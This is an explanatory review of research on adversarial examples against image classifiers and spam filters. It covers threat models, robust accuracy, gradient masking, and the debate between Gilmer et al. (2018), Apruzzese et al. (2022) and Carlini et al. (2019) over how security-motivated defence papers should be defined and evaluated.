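# What a security-motivated paper on adversarial examples should define, justify and evaluate

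## Adversarial examples, threat models and the state of defence research in 2018

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make a machine learning model err. The best-known examples are photographs with changes too faint for a person to notice, which make an image-recognition program name the wrong object. Another example is a spam email with telltale words misspelt to get past a filter. Researchers have studied such inputs intensively since 2013, some to understand why otherwise accurate models fail this way, and others because they expect attackers to exploit the failures. By 2018, researchers worried about attackers had proposed dozens of defences and had tested most of them in much the same way. That July, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* what these tests had to do with security.

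### Classifiers and the 2013 discovery

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers in this research are neural networks, which pass the brightness values of an image's pixels through layers of arithmetic with adjustable weights and output a score for every label. The label with the highest score is the network's answer. Developers train the network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the correct label gets a low score. They then run the network on a test set, which consists of labelled inputs kept out of training. The share of the test set that it labels correctly is its clean accuracy.

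Research on adversarial examples often uses three image datasets. MNIST has 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour images of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet has larger photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Carlini and Wagner (2017) report in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that, in 2017, a standard network reached 99.4% clean accuracy on MNIST and the best networks reached 95% on CIFAR-10.

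Test-set figures predict performance in use only if the inputs in use resemble the test set. The usual assumption is that all examples are drawn independently from the same source. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) points out that an attacker breaks both parts of this assumption, because attackers can send inputs unlike anything in the test set and can repeatedly send one input that works.

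In 2013 Szegedy and others took images that an accurate network labelled correctly and used an optimisation algorithm to search for tiny changes that would alter the label. They found such changes reliably, and on ImageNet a person could not tell the altered images from the originals. The same altered image often caused errors in other networks too, including networks that differed in design or had learned from different images. Biggio and others published similar attacks the same year. The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), in which a network labelled a panda a gibbon, with high confidence, after a change to each pixel no bigger than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

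Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why small changes to an input can have a large effect on the output. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by a small amount $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the total moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels, three colours), so if the average weight were 0.1, a shift of only 0.01 in each value would move the total by about 3. Neural networks are not linear, but the three researchers argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

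### Two senses of the term

Szegedy and others used "adversarial example" for their slightly altered images, and many papers still use the term in that narrow sense, to mean a small change to an input that the model handled correctly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines it roughly this way. Gilmer and colleagues adopted the broad sense, which covers any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. That definition comes from OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a blog post that Goodfellow wrote with five colleagues.

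Goodfellow, who coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, described two consequences of the broad sense. First, an adversarial example doesn't have to start from a clean image. He counted his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which he took to confuse a vision model and which the model tagged only as "material". Second, the attack doesn't have to succeed. If only successful attempts counted, a model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, so there would be no point in measuring it.

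The definition of an adversarial example determines what a defence has to stop. Hidden voice commands, for example, are sounds that a phone's speech recogniser accepts as an instruction but a human listener can't make out as speech. They are a plausible way to attack a phone, but Carlini and Wagner (2016) remarked in a footnote to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that they are not strictly adversarial examples, because they don't resemble an original input. Definitions that require this resemblance also differ. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that only some require the model to have labelled the original correctly.

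### Perturbations and threat models

Write an image as a list of numbers $x$, and the change to it as a second list $\delta$ of the same length, so that the altered image is $x+\delta$. The change $\delta$ is the perturbation. Researchers measure its size with a norm, a rule that turns a list of numbers into a single size, usually one from the $l_p$ family:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

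Suppose an attacker changes the brightness of three grey pixels from 100, 150 and 200 to 104, 150 and 197, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The differences are 4, 0 and −3. Their $l_2$ norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, which is 5. Their $l_\infty$ norm is the size of the largest change to any one pixel, which is 4. What researchers call the $l_0$ norm is the number of pixels that differ, which is 2.

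An $l_p$ bound is a cap, written $\epsilon$, on that size. Under an $l_\infty$ bound of 8, a pixel of brightness 100 can take any value from 92 to 108, and every other pixel can change by as much at the same time. Many papers rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, which makes this bound 0.031. If the cap is tight enough that a picture of a truck stays a picture of a truck, researchers can reuse the original label instead of paying someone to look at each altered image. But the cap is a crude measure of what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues gave the example of sliding a whole image sideways by one pixel, which a viewer would hardly notice but is a large perturbation under any $l_p$ norm.

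The bound is one part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, organises its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning under similar headings. For an untargeted attacker any wrong label will do, while a targeted attacker needs a particular one. A burglar facing a face-recognition lock, for example, needs a targeted attack, because only passing for someone with access will open the lock. An $l_p$ bound is an assumption about capabilities, because it limits which inputs the attacker can submit.

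Papers commonly call an attacker white-box if the attacker knows the model completely, and black-box otherwise. White-box is fairly clear, but readers learn very little from "black-box" alone because, as Goodfellow complained, papers have used it for widely different amounts of access. For instance, Gilmer and colleagues described a black-box attacker who can submit inputs and see the resulting labels. The black-box attacker in Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper knows the type of defence and how it was trained, but not its exact parameters.

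### Robust accuracy, and why a weak attack flatters a model

Once a threat model fixes the bound, the attacker's task becomes a maximisation problem. Given an image $x$ with true label $y$, a classifier $f$ and a loss $L$, the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that does the most damage:

$$\delta_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

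Most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how the loss changes when each pixel changes slightly. The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step that moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and moves the image back within the bound whenever a step exceeds it.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the worst change that the threat model allows:

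$$\text{robust accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the label stays the same under every permitted perturbation and 0 if any perturbation changes it, and the $\mathbb{E}$ averages over inputs. Gilmer and colleagues gave the corresponding error rate, which is one minus this quantity when the attack is optimal. They noted that the literature often calls this error rate "adversarial robustness", which is confusing because a higher number means a less robust model.

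Nobody can compute the minimum by trying every possible perturbation. An $l_\infty$ bound of 8 allows up to 17 values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, and the exact problem is NP-hard in general, so no known fast method always solves it. Random sampling is also inadequate because failures may be very rare. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

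Researchers run a particular attack and report the accuracy that remains. Suppose that for 90 of 100 test images some permitted perturbation would cause an error, but a weak attack finds such a perturbation for only 20 of them. The paper will report a robust accuracy of 80% when the true figure is 10%. Ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate that can come out too high or too low. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) showed that the measured risk under attack can underestimate the true risk but never exceed it. They called the gap between the two the model's obscurity to that attack.

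A designer can create such a gap without meaning to. OpenAI's post gives a thought experiment in which a classifier stops reporting probabilities and outputs only its top label. A tiny change to the image then usually leaves the output unchanged, so gradient-based attacks fail because they have no gradient to follow. But the classifier still mislabels every image it mislabelled before. An attacker can train a substitute model with a gradient and find adversarial examples for it, which often work on the original too. Researchers call this kind of failed defence gradient masking.

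The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat the specific defence being tested. Carlini and Wagner showed how much this matters by testing a detector that added an eleventh label, "adversarial", to MNIST's ten digits. It caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples they had made for an unprotected network. When they ran the same attack on the protected network itself, it succeeded every time, with an average perturbation about a tenth larger.

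### Defence research in 2018

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty recent defence papers assumed the same rules for the attacker, often without stating them. The attacker receives an image drawn at random from the test data, may add a perturbation within an $l_p$ bound, and succeeds if the model mislabels the result. Robust accuracy under these standard rules was the usual measure of success, and in some papers the only one. Many papers cited security as their motivation, describing small perturbations as a "major security concern" or a "great security danger" for commercial systems.

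By 2018, three papers had shown that 18 proposed defences were weaker than their designers reported. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner attacked defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs and had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their new attacks succeeded 100% of the time. Their 2017 paper tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Five added no robustness against a tailored attack, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defeated the other seven defences, six completely and one partly.

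The last of these three papers is the most telling because it examined all nine techniques at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, rather than selecting weak ones. It tested each technique under the threat model in its original paper, so a changed threat model can't explain the results. Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a different method, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs and so doesn't need a usable gradient inside the model. Their results, with $l_\infty$ bounds of 8 for CIFAR-10 and 2 for ImageNet, were as follows.

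| Defence | Images | Accuracy under the original type of attack | Accuracy under stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | under 10% |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |
| Random changes to the input | ImageNet | 36% | under 1% |
| Non-differentiable transformations | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | no substantial reduction |

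The exception in the bottom row is the method from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which runs the attacker's maximisation inside the training loop so that the network learns from the worst perturbations found for each image. The paper reported 89% accuracy under attack on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues tried to break the defence and measured 47% on CIFAR-10. Real progress was therefore possible under the standard rules, and careful attackers could distinguish it from illusory progress. The gain was modest, though, since the network still misclassified more than half of the CIFAR-10 images when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255.

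Better attacks can correct an inflated robustness figure, but the corrected figure may still be irrelevant to what a real attacker would do. The standard rules for measuring robust accuracy assume an attacker who receives a random image and has to stay close to it, whereas a spammer writes the whole message. Gilmer and colleagues therefore asked security-motivated authors to do more, starting with identifying a real system that fits their definition of an adversarial example. Other researchers thought a precise threat model was enough, or that small perturbations were worth studying for reasons unrelated to attackers.

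## The view that a security claim should begin with a real system

Authors who say that a defence makes a model more secure are claiming that it hinders an attacker who wants the model to err. Gilmer and colleagues argued that readers can't judge such a claim unless the authors describe the attacker and the system under attack. In their opinion, the best defence papers set out a realistic attack, "ideally inspired by actual attacks against a real system".

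### What the 2018 paper asks of authors

The most basic request from Gilmer and colleagues is that authors define an adversarial example. They had often had to infer a paper's rules from its experiments, and vague rules had already wasted effort, as in research on detecting adversarial examples. If the attacker has to commit to a method before the defender trains a detector, the defender can collect samples of the attacker's output and train on those. If the attacker can study the finished detector first, the defender has no fixed pattern to train on. Many detection papers did not make clear which situation they assumed. Gilmer and colleagues thought that clearer rules might have prevented the cycle in which researchers proposed detectors and Carlini and Wagner broke them.

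Authors should "motivate this definition by at least one real system", and it would be better still if they secured one. A real system provides facts that a benchmark can't. For example, a social media site might use a classifier to block intimate pictures posted to harass someone. The site may ban an account the first time it uploads a forbidden picture, so an attacker may get very few tries, even though a researcher might assume that the attacker knows the model and its training data completely. Users can also report pictures that the classifier misses, so a fairly weak classifier might be good enough. Sometimes the best fix is outside the classifier. A voice assistant, for instance, can alert its owner whenever it receives a command, which makes it much harder to issue one secretly. In 2018 the five researchers knew of no applied work under the standard rules that tried to secure a real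 system and modelled the threats to it.

They also asked authors to consider carefully what the attacker starts from. Under the standard rules, the attacker starts from a random test image, which doesn't suit every attacker. Someone who only wants to get something offensive onto a social network can start from any offensive picture, and an evaluation should allow for that. If a filter misses one such picture in a thousand, an attacker with a single random picture will nearly always fail, while an attacker with three thousand to choose from probably has one that works.

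Many defences raise the error rate on ordinary test images. Authors who accept this trade-off should explain why their application can tolerate the extra mistakes. The argument depends on the application, because losing an important email is worse for a user than seeing one extra advertisement. Authors should also watch for signs of an incomplete evaluation, such as a defence that appears to do better against a stronger attacker.

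### Two paths and a low bar

Gilmer and colleagues suggested that authors with no real system in mind either widen their idea of an adversarial example until it fits a realistic threat model, or keep studying small perturbations and give a more specific reason for doing so, probably one unrelated to security.

The five researchers objected to adopting a bound without showing that any attacker has to respect it, not to norms as such. They exempted a 2004 paper by Dalvi and others on spam, which limited how many features of a message the spammer could change, because it gave a realistic justification for the limit.

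The standard of proof is also modest. One sufficiently motivating example is enough to justify a set of rules, and an honest attempt at the analysis is acceptable, "even in the form of a rough outline". Gilmer and colleagues called their own scenarios sketches and admitted that they didn't know all the relevant facts about the products involved. In one sketch, an attacker hides a command in an innocent-sounding advertisement or voicemail so that a voice assistant makes a purchase or unlocks a security system. They found that they also had to assume that the device doesn't confirm the command aloud and that somebody suspicious is in the room. An attacker who didn't mind the device announcing the purchase would have little reason to disguise the command.

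This bar is low enough that an inventive author can find a story for almost any set of rules. But readers can examine a story, for example by asking whether the device really stays silent. A bare $l_\infty$ bound of 8 gives them nothing comparable to check.

### Spammers who misspell words

Gilmer and colleagues cited a spam filter from 2006 as a model for the work they wanted. In *Spam Filtering using Inexact String Matching*, Sculley, Wachman and Brodley addressed a trick that spammers were already using. Traditional filters classified messages by their words. If a spammer writes "Vi@gra", the word may be new to the filter, but readers still understand the advertisement. Sculley and colleagues listed the 25 most common variants of "Viagra" in a 2005 collection of spam, including "Viiagra", "V|agra" and "V1AAGRRA", and counted hundreds more.

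A word-based filter can learn the common variants from enough examples, but most variants are rare. Spammers can also delete the space between two words, which alone creates 2.5 billion possible new "words" from a dictionary of 50,000.

The three researchers adapted their solution from biology, where similar methods measure the resemblance between genes that have gained, lost or swapped letters. Their filter records which short runs of characters, rather than which words, occur anywhere in the message. The three-character runs in "Viagra" are "Via", "iag", "agr" and "gra". "Viiagra" still contains the last three, so the misspelling removes only one of the four. For every run, the filter also records a copy without its second character. This helps with substitutions, because "Viag" and "V|ag" are different runs but both become "Vag". A linear classifier then scores the message from these runs.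 During training, it adjusts its weights whenever it classifies a message incorrectly, or correctly but by a small margin.

Sculley and colleagues designed their method to meet the demands of a working mail service. The original biological methods allow mismatches at any position, which makes them too slow for industrial-scale filtering, so the researchers allowed a mismatch at only one fixed position. This worked about as well in their spam tests.

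They entered the filter in the spam competition at the 2006 Text Retrieval Conference and came second overall. The competition's main measure amounts to the chance that a filter ranks a random legitimate message as more spam-like than a random piece of spam. On a public collection of English mail, the version with runs of up to four characters scored 0.06%, against 0.3% for the median entry. It did less well on two private collections, scoring slightly worse than the median on one. Its results on Chinese mail were nearly perfect, but so many other filters also did well that Sculley and colleagues suspected a flaw in the collection. *Relaxed Online SVMs*, which describes a later entry to the competition, reports that runs of exactly four characters consistently gave the best results.

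This evaluation is thin by the standards that Carlini and others apply to image defences. Sculley and colleagues ran no separate test on misspelt spam, so the scores don't show how much the character runs contributed. They also didn't test the filter against a spammer who knew how it worked and wrote messages to beat it. Gilmer and colleagues conceded that the filter would still make errors in the worst case, and that nobody had built a perfect one since. They still admired the work and chose the paper as a model, because the attack was so common at the time. A reviewer who cared only about worst-case robust accuracy might well have rejected it.

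### The debt to earlier security research

Much of this advice predates the 2013 discovery that set off the research on images, as Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged. They cited a review by Biggio and Roli, which describes how the newer work on small perturbations developed mostly without close connections to earlier research on spam, malware and network intrusion.

Much of the 2018 framework comes from *The security of machine learning*, by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010). They distinguished a spammer who wants to get one particular message past the filter from one who will send any message that gets through. Gilmer and colleagues credited them with this distinction when raising the question of starting points. Barreno and colleagues also noted that a heavily disguised message may sell less. A spammer therefore has a reason to limit the changes, but the limit depends on how much disguise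 customers will tolerate and has no fixed size in any norm. Barreno and colleagues cited the Sculley filter as a defence against such disguises, and warned that changes which make an algorithm more robust in the worst case will generally make it less effective on average.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues extended the same framework and discussed how each application limits what an attacker can do. They advised designers to assume that they can keep very little secret, but warned that assuming an attacker knows the algorithm, features and data exactly may make the analysis too pessimistic. Designers have to work out what a realistic attacker could learn and what difference that information would make. Gilmer and colleagues quoted this advice on the attacker's knowledge at length.

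The older research doesn't support the 2018 position on every point. When Barreno and colleagues were unsure about an attacker's capabilities, they preferred to overestimate them, and described this as common practice in computer security. They also assigned costs to the attacker and the defender for each possible labelling of each input. Gilmer and colleagues reduced these costs to success or failure for simplicity, and left it to others to reintroduce them.

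### Whole systems and their costs

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) made costs central again. Four of its six authors worked in industry, at Meta, Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence. Apruzzese and colleagues described the 2018 paper as perhaps the closest to their own, but thought it focused too much on computer vision and deep learning. They took four positions, each phrased with "must", but added that work that ignores them can still be valid.

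Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a threat model must describe the attacker's view of every component of a machine learning system. Software usually prepares the model's input, for example by resizing or filtering it, and other software decides what to do with the output. An attacker who knows everything about the model but nothing about the preparation therefore has only limited knowledge of the system. The preparation can also be the target. Apruzzese and colleagues cited an attack by Xiao and others on the step that shrinks an image before classification. The small image shows something different from the original, so the system gets the original wrong even though the model labels the small image correctly.

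To describe such attackers precisely, Apruzzese and colleagues recommended replacing "white-box" and "black-box" with a statement that the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of a named component. They also recommended specifying whether the attacker can read or alter each component, and whether the system returns a score along with the label.

They also held that a threat model must include costs for both sides. Their starting point was Biggio and Roli's advice to defend proactively, which means modelling an adversary, simulating the attack, and developing a countermeasure if the attack has a relevant impact. Apruzzese and colleagues added a cost at each stage:

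1. The designer compares what the attacker stands to gain with what the attack would cost to carry out. A large gain at a low cost makes an attack very likely.
2. The designer simulates the attack to estimate the damage. Likelihood and damage together give the risk.
3. The designer estimates the cost of a countermeasure, including the work of building it, its upkeep and any loss of performance, and weighs that cost against the risk.

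Apruzzese and colleagues used only "high" and "low" for these quantities, but invented figures can illustrate the reasoning. Suppose that a crude attack has a 50% chance of succeeding in the coming year and would cost a company $200,000. The expected loss is $100,000, so a filter that reliably stops the attack is worth buying for $20,000. Now suppose that another attack would do the same damage but has only a 1% chance of succeeding because it needs months of a specialist's time. The expected loss is then $2,000, and the $20,000 is better spent elsewhere.

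Researchers often measure the resources an attack needs by counting its queries to the model, which leaves out the attacker's labour. In one contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, the winning team used the fewest queries but was the last of the top four to complete a perfect attack. Apruzzese and colleagues suggested estimating labour from the time it takes to write the attack's code, but admitted that this is imperfect.

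They also warned against assuming that whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses. Barreno and colleagues had made roughly that assumption to simplify their exposition. If a criminal gets past a commercial malware detector, locks a customer's files and collects a ransom, the customer loses the money. The company that built the detector may lose almost nothing if its contract limits its liability, and it might even earn a fee from a customer who refuses to pay and needs help recovering the files. The people best placed to build a countermeasure may therefore have little financial reason to do so, beyond protecting their reputation.

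Estimates like these require information that outsiders rarely have, so Apruzzese and colleagues wanted industry and academia to work together. Only a fifth of the recent papers they surveyed included experiments on real systems. Even a successful attack on a closed product can be hard to interpret. When Pajola and Conti made Google Translate produce wrong translations by altering characters in a text, nobody outside Google could determine whether the fault lay in the model or in the text preprocessing. Apruzzese and colleagues didn't expect companies to publish their systems, so they proposed smaller steps, such as rewarding people who report flaws, assigning staff to answer researchers' requests, and sharing outline diagrams of how a product works.

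The remaining position concerns releasing code. About half of the surveyed papers came with code, and Apruzzese and colleagues suspected that some of the other researchers had withheld theirs for fear of criticism. They called for a "just culture", in which people learn from mistakes rather than assign blame for them. Their example was DeepSec, a platform for testing attacks and defences, whose published evaluation was later found to be flawed. Critics found some of the flaws because the developers had released the code, and other researchers could then avoid the same mistakes. For work that relies on private data, Apruzzese and colleagues asked for descriptions detailed enough for others to rebuild the model.

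### Attacks that nobody has made yet

Security researchers have a strong reason to resist this view. If they study only the attacks they can already see, they will always respond too late. Huang and colleagues compared security to chess, in which a player has to anticipate the opponent's reply, and Apruzzese and colleagues accepted that no one can rule out that powerful attackers will target machine learning models in the future.

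Gilmer and colleagues preferred a recorded attack but didn't require one. They wanted rules that fit systems "that actually exist and that plausibly have motivated attackers", and they encouraged researchers to consider hypothetical threats as long as they kept a bias towards real situations. They also argued that researchers who begin with simple attacks are still preparing for future ones. If a classifier fails when an amateur scribbles on the background of a picture, it will also fail against an expert who has the same freedom and knows the model completely, so stopping the amateur is a necessary step towards stopping the expert.

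Apruzzese and colleagues replied with a point about priorities, which they illustrated with a Twitter exchange from July 2022. An employee of the security company Sophos had written that adversarial examples weren't a first priority there. Biggio answered that searching for them could still reveal blind spots, even in complex systems. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at Sophos, asked why anyone should put them first when plenty of more common attacks already got through. He added that computing an adversarial example was easy compared with building a tool that could produce varied attacks without leaving a recognisable trace. Biggio maintained that the research made attacks harder and showed people that models don't learn what their makers expect. Apruzzese and colleagues thought that both men had a point, because Sophos was worried about large-scale attacks, while many academic papers deal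 with a subtler attacker. They considered it legitimate for researchers to study an attacker with perfect knowledge, but also reasonable for a company with a limited budget to deal with more likely threats first.

This is sensible advice for a company, but it depends heavily on the estimate of likelihood. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that it is extremely difficult to prove from a malicious input whether its maker used a gradient or an educated guess, so records of past attacks are an uncertain guide. Attacks can also quickly become easier. Once somebody publishes a tool, an attack that takes a specialist months may take an amateur an afternoon, and a defence that wasn't worth building before may be overdue. This is less of a problem for the 2018 recommendations, which call for a plausible attacker and a real target but not a forecast of when the attack will come.

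## The view that a precise worst-case threat model can be enough

Seven months after Gilmer and colleagues published their critique, one of them, Goodfellow, co-wrote a paper with Carlini, Athalye, Mądry and others that had a different emphasis. Carlini and colleagues agreed that a security defence should address a believable attacker. But they thought a defence could be worth testing even if nobody would ever attack the model, for instance to learn how badly it might fail in unlucky conditions. Such a defence still needs a threat model, because without one nobody can show that it has failed.

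### Claims that an experiment can contradict

Suppose the designers of an image classifier claim that it is robust without saying which changes to an image count. If a critic alters a photograph of a cat so that the classifier labels it a dog, the designers can dismiss the change as too large, and the next one too, so no experiment can contradict them. If they accept every change, the critic can refute the claim by pasting a dog over the cat.

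Athalye and colleagues gave an example of a claim that avoids both problems: 90% accuracy when no pixel value changes by more than 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attacker has full access to the model. Anyone who makes the model misclassify more than 10% of the test images within that bound refutes the claim.

Carlini and colleagues held critics to the designers' threat model too. If the designers claim robustness to perturbations with an $l_2$ norm of up to 1.5, a critic's attack has to stay within that limit. A change of 0.1 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image may look small, but its $l_2$ norm is $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.5. An attack of that size may usefully show that the defence has limited practical use, but it doesn't refute the claim of robustness up to 1.5.

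Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its $l_\infty$ bound of 0.3, on images in which they had altered only the background, leaving the digit and a two-pixel margin around it unchanged. A person could still read every digit, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. This didn't refute the designers' claim, because the changes were far outside the bound, but the model would be useless against someone who can alter the background.

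The rule is fair to designers, but it also lets them choose a threat model whose limits no attacker would keep to, and then successfully defend against the attacks it allows. Precision alone can't prevent this, which is why the 2018 recommendations start with the attacker.

A claim is also hard to contradict if nobody else can run the defence. When Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences from ICLR 2018, only four came with complete source code, and the researchers spent five times as long rebuilding defences as evaluating them. Carlini and colleagues therefore asked authors to release both their code and the trained model that produced the published results.

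### What the attacker may know

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues applied Kerckhoffs' principle to machine learning, arguing that designers can't count on keeping an algorithm secret, so they should assume that the attacker knows the defence completely.

Designers may still keep something like a cryptographic key secret, if they can easily replace it when it leaks and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, as long as the threat model lets the attacker know how the system draws them. A fixed list of random numbers added to the network's output doesn't qualify, because an attacker who knows the network's original output can find them by subtraction. If the network gives "cat" a score of 0.7 and the service returns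 0.9, the hidden number is 0.2.

Huang and colleagues warned that assuming an attacker has exact knowledge may be too pessimistic. The argument for assuming it anyway is that robustness against an attacker who knows everything implies robustness against one who knows less, while the reverse doesn't hold. But a defence that fails against the fully informed attacker may still work against a less informed one. One of the ICLR 2018 defences rebuilt each picture from small patches of clean images. Athalye and colleagues defeated it, but noted that it might be stronger against an attacker who didn't know exactly how the rebuilding worked.

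The same researchers refused to limit the attacker's computing power. They wrote that robustness hasn't increased if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) accepted that a defence can rest on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but only if an attack needs more computation than current technology can deliver, not just a day on a cluster of graphics processors.

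The attacker's costs, which Apruzzese and colleagues emphasised, affect how likely an attack is, not whether a defence works. A threat model may still reasonably include limits that the defender can enforce. For example, a service can cap how many queries an account makes, but nobody can stop attackers from computing for longer on their own machines.

### Adaptive attacks and the ICLR 2018 defences

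A defence that stops every known attack may achieve very little. Carlini (2018) illustrated this in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, a web page that the 2019 paper later replaced. His example was a cipher that moves each letter forward 13 places in the alphabet, which anyone can read by moving the letters back. If the designer switches to 14 places, the old attack fails, but the cipher is no more secure, because the attacker will switch to 14 as well. By Carlini's count there were already more than 200 defence papers, and well over half contained a defence that worked against existing attacks. Another such defence would add nothing unless it also withstood an attacker who had studied it.

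Carlini and colleagues called the adaptive evaluation the most important section of any defence paper. They wanted designers to ask why existing attacks fail against the defence, then change those attacks or invent new ones until they had tried everything that might work. Designers have a harder task than critics because they have to show that no successful attack exists, while a critic needs to find only one.

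The seven ICLR 2018 defences that Athalye and colleagues defeated all made the gradient useless to an attacker, in one of three ways. Some included a calculation with no usable gradient. Others added randomness, so that the gradient pointed in a different direction each time. The rest put the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew too large to use.

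One of the random defences resized each ImageNet picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a larger frame. Its designers had tested it against attacks built for a small set of sizes and positions, the strongest of which reduced its accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on the full range as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues estimated the average gradient from a sample of random transformations at each step, without trying every combination, and reduced the accuracy to zero.

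Athalye and colleagues had one partial success, against Defense-GAN. This defence replaces an MNIST image with a similar one made by a generator, a network that produces artificial digits, and classifies the replacement. They found adversarial examples among the images that the generator could produce. A perfect version of the defence would have passed these to the classifier unchanged and failed completely. The real version's replacements were imperfect, and this flaw, rather than the idea behind the defence, limited the attack's success rate to 45%.

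### Signs of a faulty evaluation

When an attack fails, either the model is robust or something is wrong with the attack. Carlini and colleagues suggested ways to tell these apart, most of which compare two attacks when the researcher already knows which should do better. An evaluator might proceed as follows:

1. Compare an attack that takes one step along the gradient with an attack that takes many. The second should succeed more often.
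2. Double the number of steps. If the attack now succeeds more often, the first run stopped too early.
3. Raise the bound until the model does no better than guessing. With an $l_\infty$ bound of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image solid grey, so no model can truly score above 10% on ten equally common classes.
4. Compare an attack that uses full knowledge of the model with one that doesn't. Full knowledge should help.
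5. Try at least 10,000 random perturbations per image. They shouldn't reveal errors that the main attack missed.
6. Combine the attacks image by image, and count an image as correctly handled only if every attack failed on it.

Gilmer and colleagues coined the term hardness inversion for a defence that seems more robust against a strictly stronger attacker. Suppose a model labels 100 test images correctly when nobody attacks it. An attacker who can't see inside the model fools it on 30 of them, and an attacker who knows it completely fools it on 20. The reported accuracy is 70% against the weaker attacker and 80% against the stronger one.

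These figures can't both be the true robust accuracy. The stronger attacker can do anything the weaker one can, including submit the same 30 altered images, so accuracy against the stronger attacker is at most 70%. If 12 of the stronger attacker's 20 successes were on images the weaker attacker also succeeded on, the two attacks together succeed on 38 images, and that accuracy is at most 62%.

Almost exactly this happened at ICLR 2018 with a defence called thermometer encoding, which turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 became 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. The designers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker with full knowledge. But adversarial examples made for a different model, without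 any access to the defended one, cut the accuracy to 67%.

Athalye and colleagues took this as a sign of a masked gradient. When they computed the gradient using a smooth approximation of the encoding, accuracy fell to 30%. That is lower than the 47% they measured for adversarial training without the encoding, apparently because the network had learned from the designers' weaker attack.

Gilmer and colleagues gave another example of hardness inversion, in which a model scores higher against an attacker who will accept any error than against one who needs a particular error. Carlini and colleagues explained that this can happen because many untargeted attacks reduce the model's confidence in the right label, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in a chosen wrong one, which sometimes works better. An evaluator should therefore try both kinds of attack.

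Passing these checks doesn't establish that a defence works. Carlini and colleagues warned that some useless defences probably satisfy their whole checklist, and that some of the strongest defences, including adversarial training, don't. A mathematical proof of robustness wouldn't depend on any particular attack, and they preferred proofs where available. In 2019, however, the best unproved defences had estimated robustness orders of magnitude better than anything researchers could prove. The available proofs also typically covered only a specific set of images, so they didn't guarantee robustness on new images submitted by users.

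### Adaptive testing in 2025 and 2026

The 2019 checklist is still in use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites it as the reason for testing with AutoAttack, a popular benchmark of four attacks that needs no tuning. The paper says AutoAttack emerged in response to the checklist's advice to use varied attacks and check that they have run for long enough. But AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so it can't meet the demand for an attack designed around the particular defence.

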